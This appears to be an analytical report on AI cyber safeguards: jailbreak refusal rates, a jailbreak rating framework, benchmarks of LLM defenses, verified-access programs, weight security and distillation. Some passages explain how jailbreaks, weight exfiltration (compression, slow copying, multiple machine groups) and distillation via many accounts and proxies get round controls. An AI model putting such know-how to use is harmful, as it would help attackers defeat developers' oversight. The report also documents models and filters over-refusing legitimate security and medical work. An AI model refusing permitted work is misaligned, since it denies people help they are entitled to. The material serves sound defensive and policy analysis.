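For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and trained its safeguards on jailbreaks found by automated attackers. For Astra, it focused on the model's own refusals and on monitoring across several conversations. The main published result is the increase in refusals on cyber jailbreaks mentioned earlier, from 59% to 91.5%.

Some of this rise probably reflects the choice of prompts. OpenAI says it expected earlier GPT models to score badly on its fixed jailbreak tests, because other AI models wrote the prompts under instructions to defeat those earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognize its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model not used in training. These tests leave out the filters, so a customer would face more resistance than the refusal rate suggests.

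A real attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance that it would refuse all of *n* attempts would be

0.915<sup>*n*</sup>

which is about 41% for ten attempts and 11% for 25. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, and someone who learns from each failure may improve. OpenAI therefore ran another test in which attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted the defense as successful only if the model gave no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

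There is little new evidence on cyber filters from the latest models. iAfrica reports results from Gray Swan's tracker for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but they concern cheating on assigned tasks. A model can do well on that measure and still help a user who asks for an attack.

### Did a failed filter take Fable 5 offline?

Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in mid-2026, apparently because of a reported failure of its safeguards. According to AI Frontiers, the US government shut the model down after an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak, meaning one that works on a limited range of requests. Anthropic later restored it for all users.

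An allegation doesn't establish that there was a failure, or how serious it was. FAR.AI's result can't establish this either, because its test counted only universal jailbreaks and so excluded any that unlocked a single task, however dangerous. A government might also react strongly to a jailbreak that produced nothing an attacker couldn't get from another model.

When Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was available again, it argued that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It published a draft scale with the announcement and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

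### How the Frontier Model Forum rates a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum's rating system for cyber jailbreaks, mentioned earlier, is called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum released version 1.0 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware notes how closely it resembles the draft from Anthropic, one of the Forum's founding members. The table shows what earns the lowest and highest marks on each of its four scores:

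| Score | What earns 0 | What earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as useful as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide each use | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

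The framework measures severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It adds the two results to reach a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be.

Suppose someone publishes a prompt that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The prompt scores 3 for ease of discovery because anyone can look it up, and 3 for ease of deployment because a novice can use it with little effort. Its scope is 0 because it works only for this kind of attack. Criminals already sell such attacks as a service, so if the model's version is no better, the capability gain is also 0. The upper limit then keeps the final rating at the bottom of the scale, even though the other scores add up to 6 out of 9. If the model could produce a stronger attack than the ones for sale, the capability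 gain would rise and the prompt's ease of use would start to affect the rating.

When a case scores 0, the Forum still expects the company to handle it under its ordinary policies.

Ratings can also become outdated because they depend on a comparison with existing tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large advantage. The same jailbreak would give no advantage today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

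This approach directs attention to the jailbreaks that add most to an attacker's abilities, but it makes the score harder to determine because an evaluator has to know what an attacker could do with every other available tool, including other companies' models. A jailbreak of a well-guarded model can also lose its rating when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak filters, even though the risk to potential victims has increased. The Forum was taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on the ratings before then.

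## What do filters cost legitimate users, and does verified access help?

A jailbreak rating measures what an attacker gains when a filter fails. Even when a strict filter works as intended, it blocks some harmless work, mostly by people such as biologists and security testers.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day and its filter refuses 500 of them. That is 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reported for its newest filter. Suppose also that biologists who study dangerous pathogens send 1,000 of the requests and get 400 of the refusals. The filter then refuses 40% of the biologists' requests and about 0.01% of everyone else's.

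In general, if *g* is a group's share of all requests, *r<sub>g</sub>* the refusal rate within the group and *r<sub>o</sub>* the rate for everyone else, then

average refusal rate = *g* × *r<sub>g</sub>* + (1 − *g*) × *r<sub>o</sub>*

The group's own refusal rate can therefore be as high as the average divided by *g*, the group's share of traffic. A filter could refuse every request from a group that sends 0.05% of the traffic and still have an average refusal rate of only 0.05%.

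Refusals also add up over long tasks. If a filter had a 2% chance of blocking each step of a security test, independently of the other steps, an agent would finish a 50-step test without interruption only 36% of the time.

Tests on specialist questions suggest that such differences are real. Google's probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and GPT-6 Astra left about one in twenty of SecureBio's harmless biology requests unanswered. Both results come from test questions, so they don't show how often a working scientist or engineer gets refused. Security professionals have complained, though, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI had warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that its safeguards might affect legitimate security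 work while it adjusted them.

The most extreme published refusal figure comes from kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report. Astra reportedly refused every task in a test called RemoteExploitBench, even with the settings for defenders OpenAI had approved. The tasks involve writing working exploits for known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL in a controlled environment, which is ordinary work for a professional security tester.

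### Scoring refusals and answers together

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this by pairing each of its more than 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts with a harmless one. It covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. Each model gets one score for giving harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests.

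In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index that combines the two kinds of error in a single score. The index averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on the refusals. It draws on Fortress, three other public tests and a new test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a security team choosing a model would learn more from the two rates separately.

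Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so the results include the effect of any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models locally, without filters. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider. This distinction matters for verified access because a provider can switch off a filter for an approved customer in moments, but the model will still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse.

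The index is less useful for measuring how much filters hinder professionals. Its first version deliberately covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas where the right response depends heavily on context. Even a very good score would therefore be little evidence of how a model treats a virologist or a security tester. Short tests may also miss refusals that appear only late in a long task. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic similarly argued in a November 2026 paper that safety tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

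### Eleven defenses compared

A defense can also make answers worse without refusing anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defenses on six small open-weight models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They measured how many harmful requests each defended model answered and how many harmless ones it refused. On some of the models, they also measured accuracy on ordinary tasks and how much extra computing the defenses required.

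The table shows seven of the defenses on Qwen2-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Sensitive-sounding" requests are harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a computer process?"

| Defense | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Sensitive-sounding requests refused | Math problems correct | Health questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 80% | 49% |
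| Perplexity check: blocks text that is hard to predict | 14% | 43.3% | 18.4% | 80% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard: a second model checks the answer | 14% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Self-Exam: the model checks its own answer | 14% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 80% | 48% |
| SmoothLLM: several runs on altered copies of the request | 11% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 72% | 48% |
| Intention Analysis: the model first works out the user's aim | 9% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 30% | 10% |
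| Self-Defend: the model first judges whether the request is safe | 0.5% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 50% | 11% |
| Self-Paraphrase: the model rewords the request first | 19.1% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 65% | 29% |

Only Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful requests, but it also refused more than a third of ordinary ones. With each of the four defenses missing from the table, Qwen2 answered slightly more harmful requests than it did with no defense. Results varied a lot between models. PriorityGoal, one of those four, tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. It cut the share of harmful requests answered from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama.

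Zhang and colleagues report that the perplexity check refused about 43% of ordinary requests on every model and stopped very few harmful ones. These figures make it hard to accept their recommendation of simple rules such as this check as the safest default for general-purpose assistants. Their reasons are that such rules add little computing and preserve test scores. The check probably left the scores alone because exam questions are written more neatly than many everyday messages.

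LlamaGuard can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on some subjects while barely affecting others. It made no difference to Qwen2's math score and caused few extra refusals of ordinary requests, but accuracy fell from 49% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 10% on law questions. The other two models tested on these subjects had similar drops. LlamaGuard presumably blocked many correct answers because they mentioned drugs, injuries or crimes. A developer who tested it only on math and casual conversation would miss these drops.

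SmoothLLM needed the most time and energy of the defenses, adding more than 400% to both on Llama, because it generates several answers for each request. This comparison may understate its value, since its designers built it to resist jailbreaks and the harmful requests here didn't use any. The models are also much older and smaller than those in current commercial services, so the figures can't be applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters, which the companies train for particular fields.

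One way to reduce needless refusals is to judge the answer instead of the request. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, note that an input filter may block a risky question even when the model would have refused or given a sensible warning. Their system, OutGuard, uses the activations of a model that handles text and images to predict whether its answer will be harmful. It is trained to treat refusals and warnings as safe and only answers that give harmful help as unsafe. They report far fewer needless refusals, with harmful answers caught about as well as by existing filters.

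This should help a student who asks an alarming question with a harmless answer. It does little for dual-use security requests, where the right decision depends on who is asking.

### How verified access works

OpenAI began addressing this in February 2026 with a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. By April, it was putting less emphasis on restricting its models' abilities and more on checking who could use the most sensitive ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, it introduced Daybreak, a service for approved defenders.

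Individuals could join the original program through an automated identity check. For Daybreak, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* invites applications from businesses and security practitioners. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their professional use of the models, and say whether they work for a government or on its behalf. OpenAI can ask for more information before or after admitting them.

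Since August, approved users have had two levels of access:

| Access | Models | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to attacks, testing fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits, authorized attacks on systems |

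Axios wrote that Blue members get GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber safeguards, but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Either way, Astra's refusal of every exploit task shows that Blue users still face strict limits. Some of these limits may come from the model's own training, which would explain why OpenAI trains separate models for Red instead of only switching off filters. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the first of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code.

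In November, OpenAI opened its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red members. The model completed 95% of the exploit tasks that Astra had refused. Looser restrictions explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is also better than Astra at most cyber tasks that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI continues to monitor members after approving them, and its rules forbid them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. It may restrict the more permissive models for customers whose requests it doesn't store, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added stricter identity and account security requirements and more frequent check-ins during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

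Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that by early September, thousands of defenders were using Daybreak in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, including security companies, defense organizations and police. Anthropic has been more restrictive with at least one model. Tech.eu reports that it held back the model's full release because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. Holding back a release keeps a model from most defenders as well as most attackers.

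### Who gets to be a defender?

Applications based on professional credentials favor large organizations. A small water company may have nobody with time to apply, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter in August asking AI developers to provide responsible access and practical help, especially for critical infrastructure.

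OpenAI followed a week later with $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for utilities, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. Help Net Security notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Credit solves the problem of price but doesn't give a small utility the staff to check and repair what the model finds, although OpenAI is also testing hands-on training with a group that supports public agencies.

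Defenders outside the United States have had to wait for the subsidy, which OpenAI planned to extend to partner countries within weeks. Some already use the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the users, all of them allies or partners of the United States. A hospital in a country with poor relations with the United States needs the same protection, but OpenAI may have good reason not to trust that country's government.

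OpenAI says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes objective criteria, such as proof of identity, applied automatically where possible. This would make individual decisions less arbitrary, but OpenAI would still write the criteria and choose which abilities to reserve for each level of access. An independent appeals process would address the concern about central control better than automation does.

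Monitoring also raises a confidentiality concern for security teams, who often work with clients' private code and unpatched flaws. A team that lets OpenAI store this material has to trust OpenAI to protect it. Daybreak customers can opt out of having their data used for training, but that doesn't stop OpenAI from keeping or reading it to look for misuse. OpenAI needs to see the data to investigate misuse, so withholding it for confidentiality would weaken the safeguard.

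Attackers may also steal or buy an approved account instead of spending hours finding a jailbreak. If each of the 2,000 approved organizations had a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 86%. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that its checks won't prevent all misuse and says it uses them alongside other safeguards. Account security and monitoring therefore matter more for approved users than for ordinary ones, even though approved users are more trustworthy on average.

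The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers consider Blue too restrictive because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This objection is strongest for tasks those models can already do, since refusing to help an approved defender with such tasks provides no protection. To address it, OpenAI would have to keep revising Blue's limits as open-weight models improve.

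### What defenders have found with the models

OpenAI's reports from its European partners give some idea of the benefits. ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four are now public. In a wider review of 27 software projects, with models from OpenAI and others, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. This high rate is useful because maintainers waste time checking false reports.

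The Polish agency CERT Polska came closest to showing an effect on attackers. With the models' help, it found six flaws in MikroTik RouterOS, which runs a widely used brand of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. However, the agency's researchers directed the work and tested the findings, and they might have found the same flaws more slowly without the models.

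These cases show that approved users can do valuable work, but without a comparison group they can't show how much of it depended on special access. OpenAI could use the subsidy program to find out, by comparing how quickly utilities repair serious flaws before and after they join, with similar utilities still waiting for access as a control. The effect on attackers would be harder to measure. OpenAI could count rejected applications and suspended member accounts, but it would miss anyone who used an open-weight model instead of applying.

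## How are model weights protected, and does it work?

Weight security is meant to prevent anyone from stealing a copy of the model. OpenAI can suspend an approved account that a criminal has bought or stolen, but it couldn't shut off a stolen copy of the model, because the thief would run it on other machines.

### What a thief gains

A thief gets the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can easily remove its refusal training. One way is the retraining described earlier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes another way to remove safety constraints, called "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on downloadable models are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models that companies release on purpose, but a thief can modify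 a stolen model in the same ways.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The most powerful models now cost billions of dollars to develop, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so a thief would save much more today. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it.

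Stolen weights could also make the filters on the original model less effective, because someone who knows a model's internals can design attacks that its probes often miss. A thief could develop these attacks on a private copy, without risking the loss of an account, and then use them on the hosted service.

The advantage of stealing a model shrinks with time, because the stolen copy stays the same while other models improve. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, a criminal who steals a leading closed model gets roughly that much of a head start over people using open-weight models. A few months might matter a great deal to a government that wants to find software flaws before its rivals repair them.

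### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of weight security now uses RAND's vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, steal a password, undermine the system that controls access, or find a way around it. Other categories cover wiretaps, break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing staff. The last category covers attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to copy it. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods, some of them cheaply. One USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

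RAND then defined five groups of attackers by their resources and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each group. Security level 3, for example, is the security needed to stop the third group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
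| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Organized criminals, corporate spies, disloyal employees | Central storage, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, a program against insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights in use |
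| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

Level 3 has two independent layers of defense, level 4 has four, and level 5 has eight. Extra layers help only if they address the path the attacker takes, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

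In 2024, RAND judged that companies could not yet reach level 5, and expected that they would need help from national security agencies to do so. The main difficulty is that a commercial model has to answer requests from the internet. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached level 2 or 3 therefore has a fairly clear meaning, unlike a claim to have reached level 5.

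Several companies have built on this scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes policies by Google DeepMind and the coding company Magic that refer to RAND's work. But companies can define the levels differently. Level 2 at G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, is supposed to make theft highly unlikely even by a state-sponsored group, while RAND's level 2 covers only opportunistic attackers.

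In July 2026, RAND extended the framework with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the theft of techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A competitor with these insights could build a similar model without stealing any weights. The extended framework lists 44 attack methods and five security levels that match the original ones. Insights are harder to protect than weights because someone can pass one on in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main defense is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

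### Which measures are cheap?

Some of the most useful measures need little equipment, such as reducing the number of people and programs with access to the weights. Most employees need only the model's answers, so a company can give them an interface that runs the model but has no function for copying it. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A good interface makes this dispute less important, because people can work with the model without being able to copy the weights.

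If two people must approve any copying of the weights, a thief who bribes one employee or steals one password still can't copy them. The rule fails if the second person approves requests without looking at them. Hardware keys are small devices that employees need to log in. They protect against fake login pages, since a copied password is useless without the device, but they do little once an attacker controls the employee's computer.

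Keeping an inventory of copies is a less obvious precaution but just as important. Developers copy weights for testing, backups and other data centers. They can't limit access to copies they don't know about, and a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine can undo all the other precautions.

Costs rise steeply at levels 4 and 5. An isolated network has few or no connections to the outside, so researchers can't just download a software package or connect a laptop to fix an urgent problem. Level 4 also requires special hardware for connections to the weights, and source-code audits of the hardware in staff devices. Level 5 restricts suppliers so severely that a company might have to develop some components itself. RAND expected some of this work to take years.

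Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor uses them, may eventually offer level 4 protection with less disruption. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, though the technology wasn't ready for this use in mid-2024. The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research or hinder collaboration.

### How an egress limit buys time

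A frontier model is an unusually large thing to steal. Anthropic uses this by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights and would probably trigger an alarm. The time needed is

time = 8 × *N* × *b* / *r*

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one, and *r* is the limit in bits per second. (A byte is 8 bits.) A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

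The limit can be this low because text takes up little space. If a token is about four bytes and the model writes 50 tokens per second, one answer needs 1,600 bits per second, and a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry about 600 answers at once.

A large service needs much more bandwidth than that in total. A million simultaneous answers would use 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to send out the whole file in 83 minutes. The developer therefore has to set a separate limit for each group of machines. A thief who controls one group with a limit of 1 megabit per second still needs 93 days, and longer if customers are using part of the connection. But a thief who controls 100 groups can take a different piece of the file from each, which cuts the time to 22 hours. The limit works only if breaking into one group doesn't give access to the others.

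Compression also helps the thief. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, usually at some cost in quality, and a thief can do the same before copying:

| Storage per weight | Size of file | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 2 bits | 0.25 terabytes | 6 hours | 23 days |

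Halving the time can more than double the thief's chances. Suppose, as an illustration, that the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The chance that a thief remains unnoticed for *n* days is

0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

which is about 0.8% for 93 days and 9% for 46 days. A theft that takes only 22 hours goes unnoticed about 95% of the time.

A thief may try to lower the daily risk of being caught by copying the file slowly or disguising pieces of it as ordinary answers. Under a limit of 100 megabits per second, a thief using 1% of the capacity would finish in 93 days and might never cause an unusual rise in traffic. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, using 1% of the capacity would take about 25 years. A tight limit therefore offers some protection even if detection fails, while a loose one depends on good detection.

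RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limiting how fast data can leave a system. Some considered it extremely useful and thought legitimate users would barely notice it. Others called it ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are plausible, because the effect depends on the system. A service that only answers text questions can work under a low limit, but a research team that moves whole models between data centers needs fast connections, and a thief would look for those first. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

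In 2025, Anthropic's limits were not yet as tight as it wanted. It expected that eventually even an attacker who had largely taken over its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. It also reported that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leave its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

### What the companies claim, and who has checked

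Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They combine the classifiers described earlier with stronger weight security. The security measures Anthropic lists are limits on outbound data, approval by two people, control over which software runs on employees' computers, and a formal process for changing its systems. C# Corner's *AI Safety Level 3 Protections Activated for Claude Opus 4* reports more than 100 security controls in total.

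Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attackers. As METR quotes the policy, these include criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that develop new methods of attack for a particular target. It is close to RAND's level 3, although Anthropic defines it in its own terms.

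METR's comparison gives the positions of four large developers as of December 2025:

| Company | Security described in its policy | RAND level named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, but not against targeted state attacks with new methods | None, but similar to 3 |
| OpenAI | Layered defenses, access management, supply chain security and audits for models with "High" capabilities | None |
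| Google DeepMind | A recommended level for each dangerous capability | 2 for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, 3 for accelerating AI research, 4 for automating it |
| Meta | Access only for a core research team, or for a small number of experts at the highest risk level | None |

Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that could help with biological or chemical weapons. That seems low, because RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google's actual security may be much better than the minimum in its policy. For models that could fully automate AI research, Google recommends level 4 but says the whole field has to adopt it. Meta promises protection at the highest risk level only as far as it is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

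These policies state goals and don't show what the companies have achieved. Anthropic's policy calls for independent checks of its threat assessments and for tests by expert outside red-teamers, but the auditors report their findings to Anthropic's management. In the passages METR quotes, none of the four policies names an outside body that has confirmed the security level a company has reached.

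The best outside evidence is a *Financial Times* report from December 4, 2026. Citing two unnamed people familiar with security assessments, it placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A rating at this level would mean the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

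*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the same assessments placed both companies below level 3, and that experts want stronger safeguards, greater government oversight and more investment. In the replies reported by ProtoThema, neither company disputes the rating. Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers requires more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

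If the rating is right, Anthropic is close to the standard it set itself in 2025 but may fall slightly short. The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 means little, because RAND's experts disagreed about exactly which measures belong there. It matters more that neither company seems close to level 4. Reaching that level would slow their research while they compete to build more powerful models, which helps explain why they haven't done so.

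### Leaks and intrusions so far

No one has run a controlled test of whether these measures prevent theft, so the record of past failures has to serve as evidence. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. Its list of attacks also includes thefts of other valuable files from companies with large security budgets. The table shows what failed in five cases:

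| Case | What got out | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the LLaMA model | Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy online |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of a model approaching GPT-4's performance | An employee of an early customer posted a copy |
| Google and others, about 2010 | Trade secrets | Employees fell for targeted phishing messages |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Source code | The Lapsus$ hacking group got in through limited access |
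| LastPass, 2022 | Customer data | An employee's personal computer had media software with a flaw that had a fix for over two years |

Meta and Mistral had each given copies of their model weights to outsiders before the weights leaked, so better security on their own networks would not have prevented the leaks. Fewer copies and tighter control over who held them might have. Neither company could recall its model once copies had spread. The same concern applies to any developer whose model runs in a partner's data center, and Anthropic's policy requires the company to document how models run there meet its standard.

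The three intrusions began with ordinary weaknesses. Hardware keys make phishing harder, and limiting which computers and programs can reach sensitive files would have helped in the LastPass case. The best practical argument for these low-cost measures is that known failures are often the kind they address. However, simple attacks are probably the easiest to detect, so the known cases may make these measures look more effective than they are.

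RAND's ratings also reflect what each group of attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that these abilities might change substantially. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), models can now find software flaws and carry out long attacks, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A criminal group with such a model may be able to use methods that only states could use two years ago. If so, RAND's level 3 measures would no longer provide level 3 protection.

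### Why the absence of known thefts is weak evidence

No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model from its developer's servers. This offers little reassurance, because most such thefts would probably stay secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may notice nothing. According to RAND, most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

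A short calculation shows how much this matters. If *p* is the chance of a theft before considering the lack of reports, and *d* is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, then

chance of a hidden theft = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 20% and nine in ten thefts became public, the absence of reports would lower the estimate to about 2%. If only one in ten became public, the estimate would fall only to about 18%.

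The value of *d* depends on the thief. An activist would probably publish the weights, and a criminal might try to sell them or demand a ransom, so the public would probably hear about either theft. A spy agency would have strong reason to use the model secretly. The lack of reported thefts so far is therefore fairly good evidence that no activist or ordinary criminal has taken a leading model, but only weak evidence that no state has. Companies that discover a theft may also prefer to keep it secret, except where the law requires them to report it.

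The cost of an attack doesn't reliably predict how likely states are to try it. A previously unknown flaw that lets an attacker take over a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that states keep collections of such flaws and use them many times, so each additional attack costs them little. Leading state-backed groups can carry out more than 100 substantial operations a year, and a model that cost billions of dollars to develop is an obvious target for them.

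### Copying abilities through the model's answers

A competitor can also copy some of a strong model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation is a normal technique when the developer permits it, but the terms of the leading American services forbid using it to build competing models.

US security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

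Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step. The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* adds that Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models.

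The developers had made similar accusations. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was working with Microsoft to ban accounts suspected of distillation, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in 2026. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, a US company, had also used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

An egress limit can't stop this, because the data leave as ordinary answers to apparently paying customers. At about four bytes per token, ten billion tokens come to 40 gigabytes, only 4% of the 1-terabyte file in the earlier example. Hardware keys and two-person approval don't help either, because nobody accesses the weights.

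RAND included distillation among its 38 methods, and its level 3 limits how many requests one set of login details can make. The companies named by the agencies get around such limits by spreading requests over many accounts. If each account could collect a million tokens a day, 1,000 accounts could collect ten billion in ten days. The companies also use proxy services known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from and get past regional restrictions. When a developer blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another.

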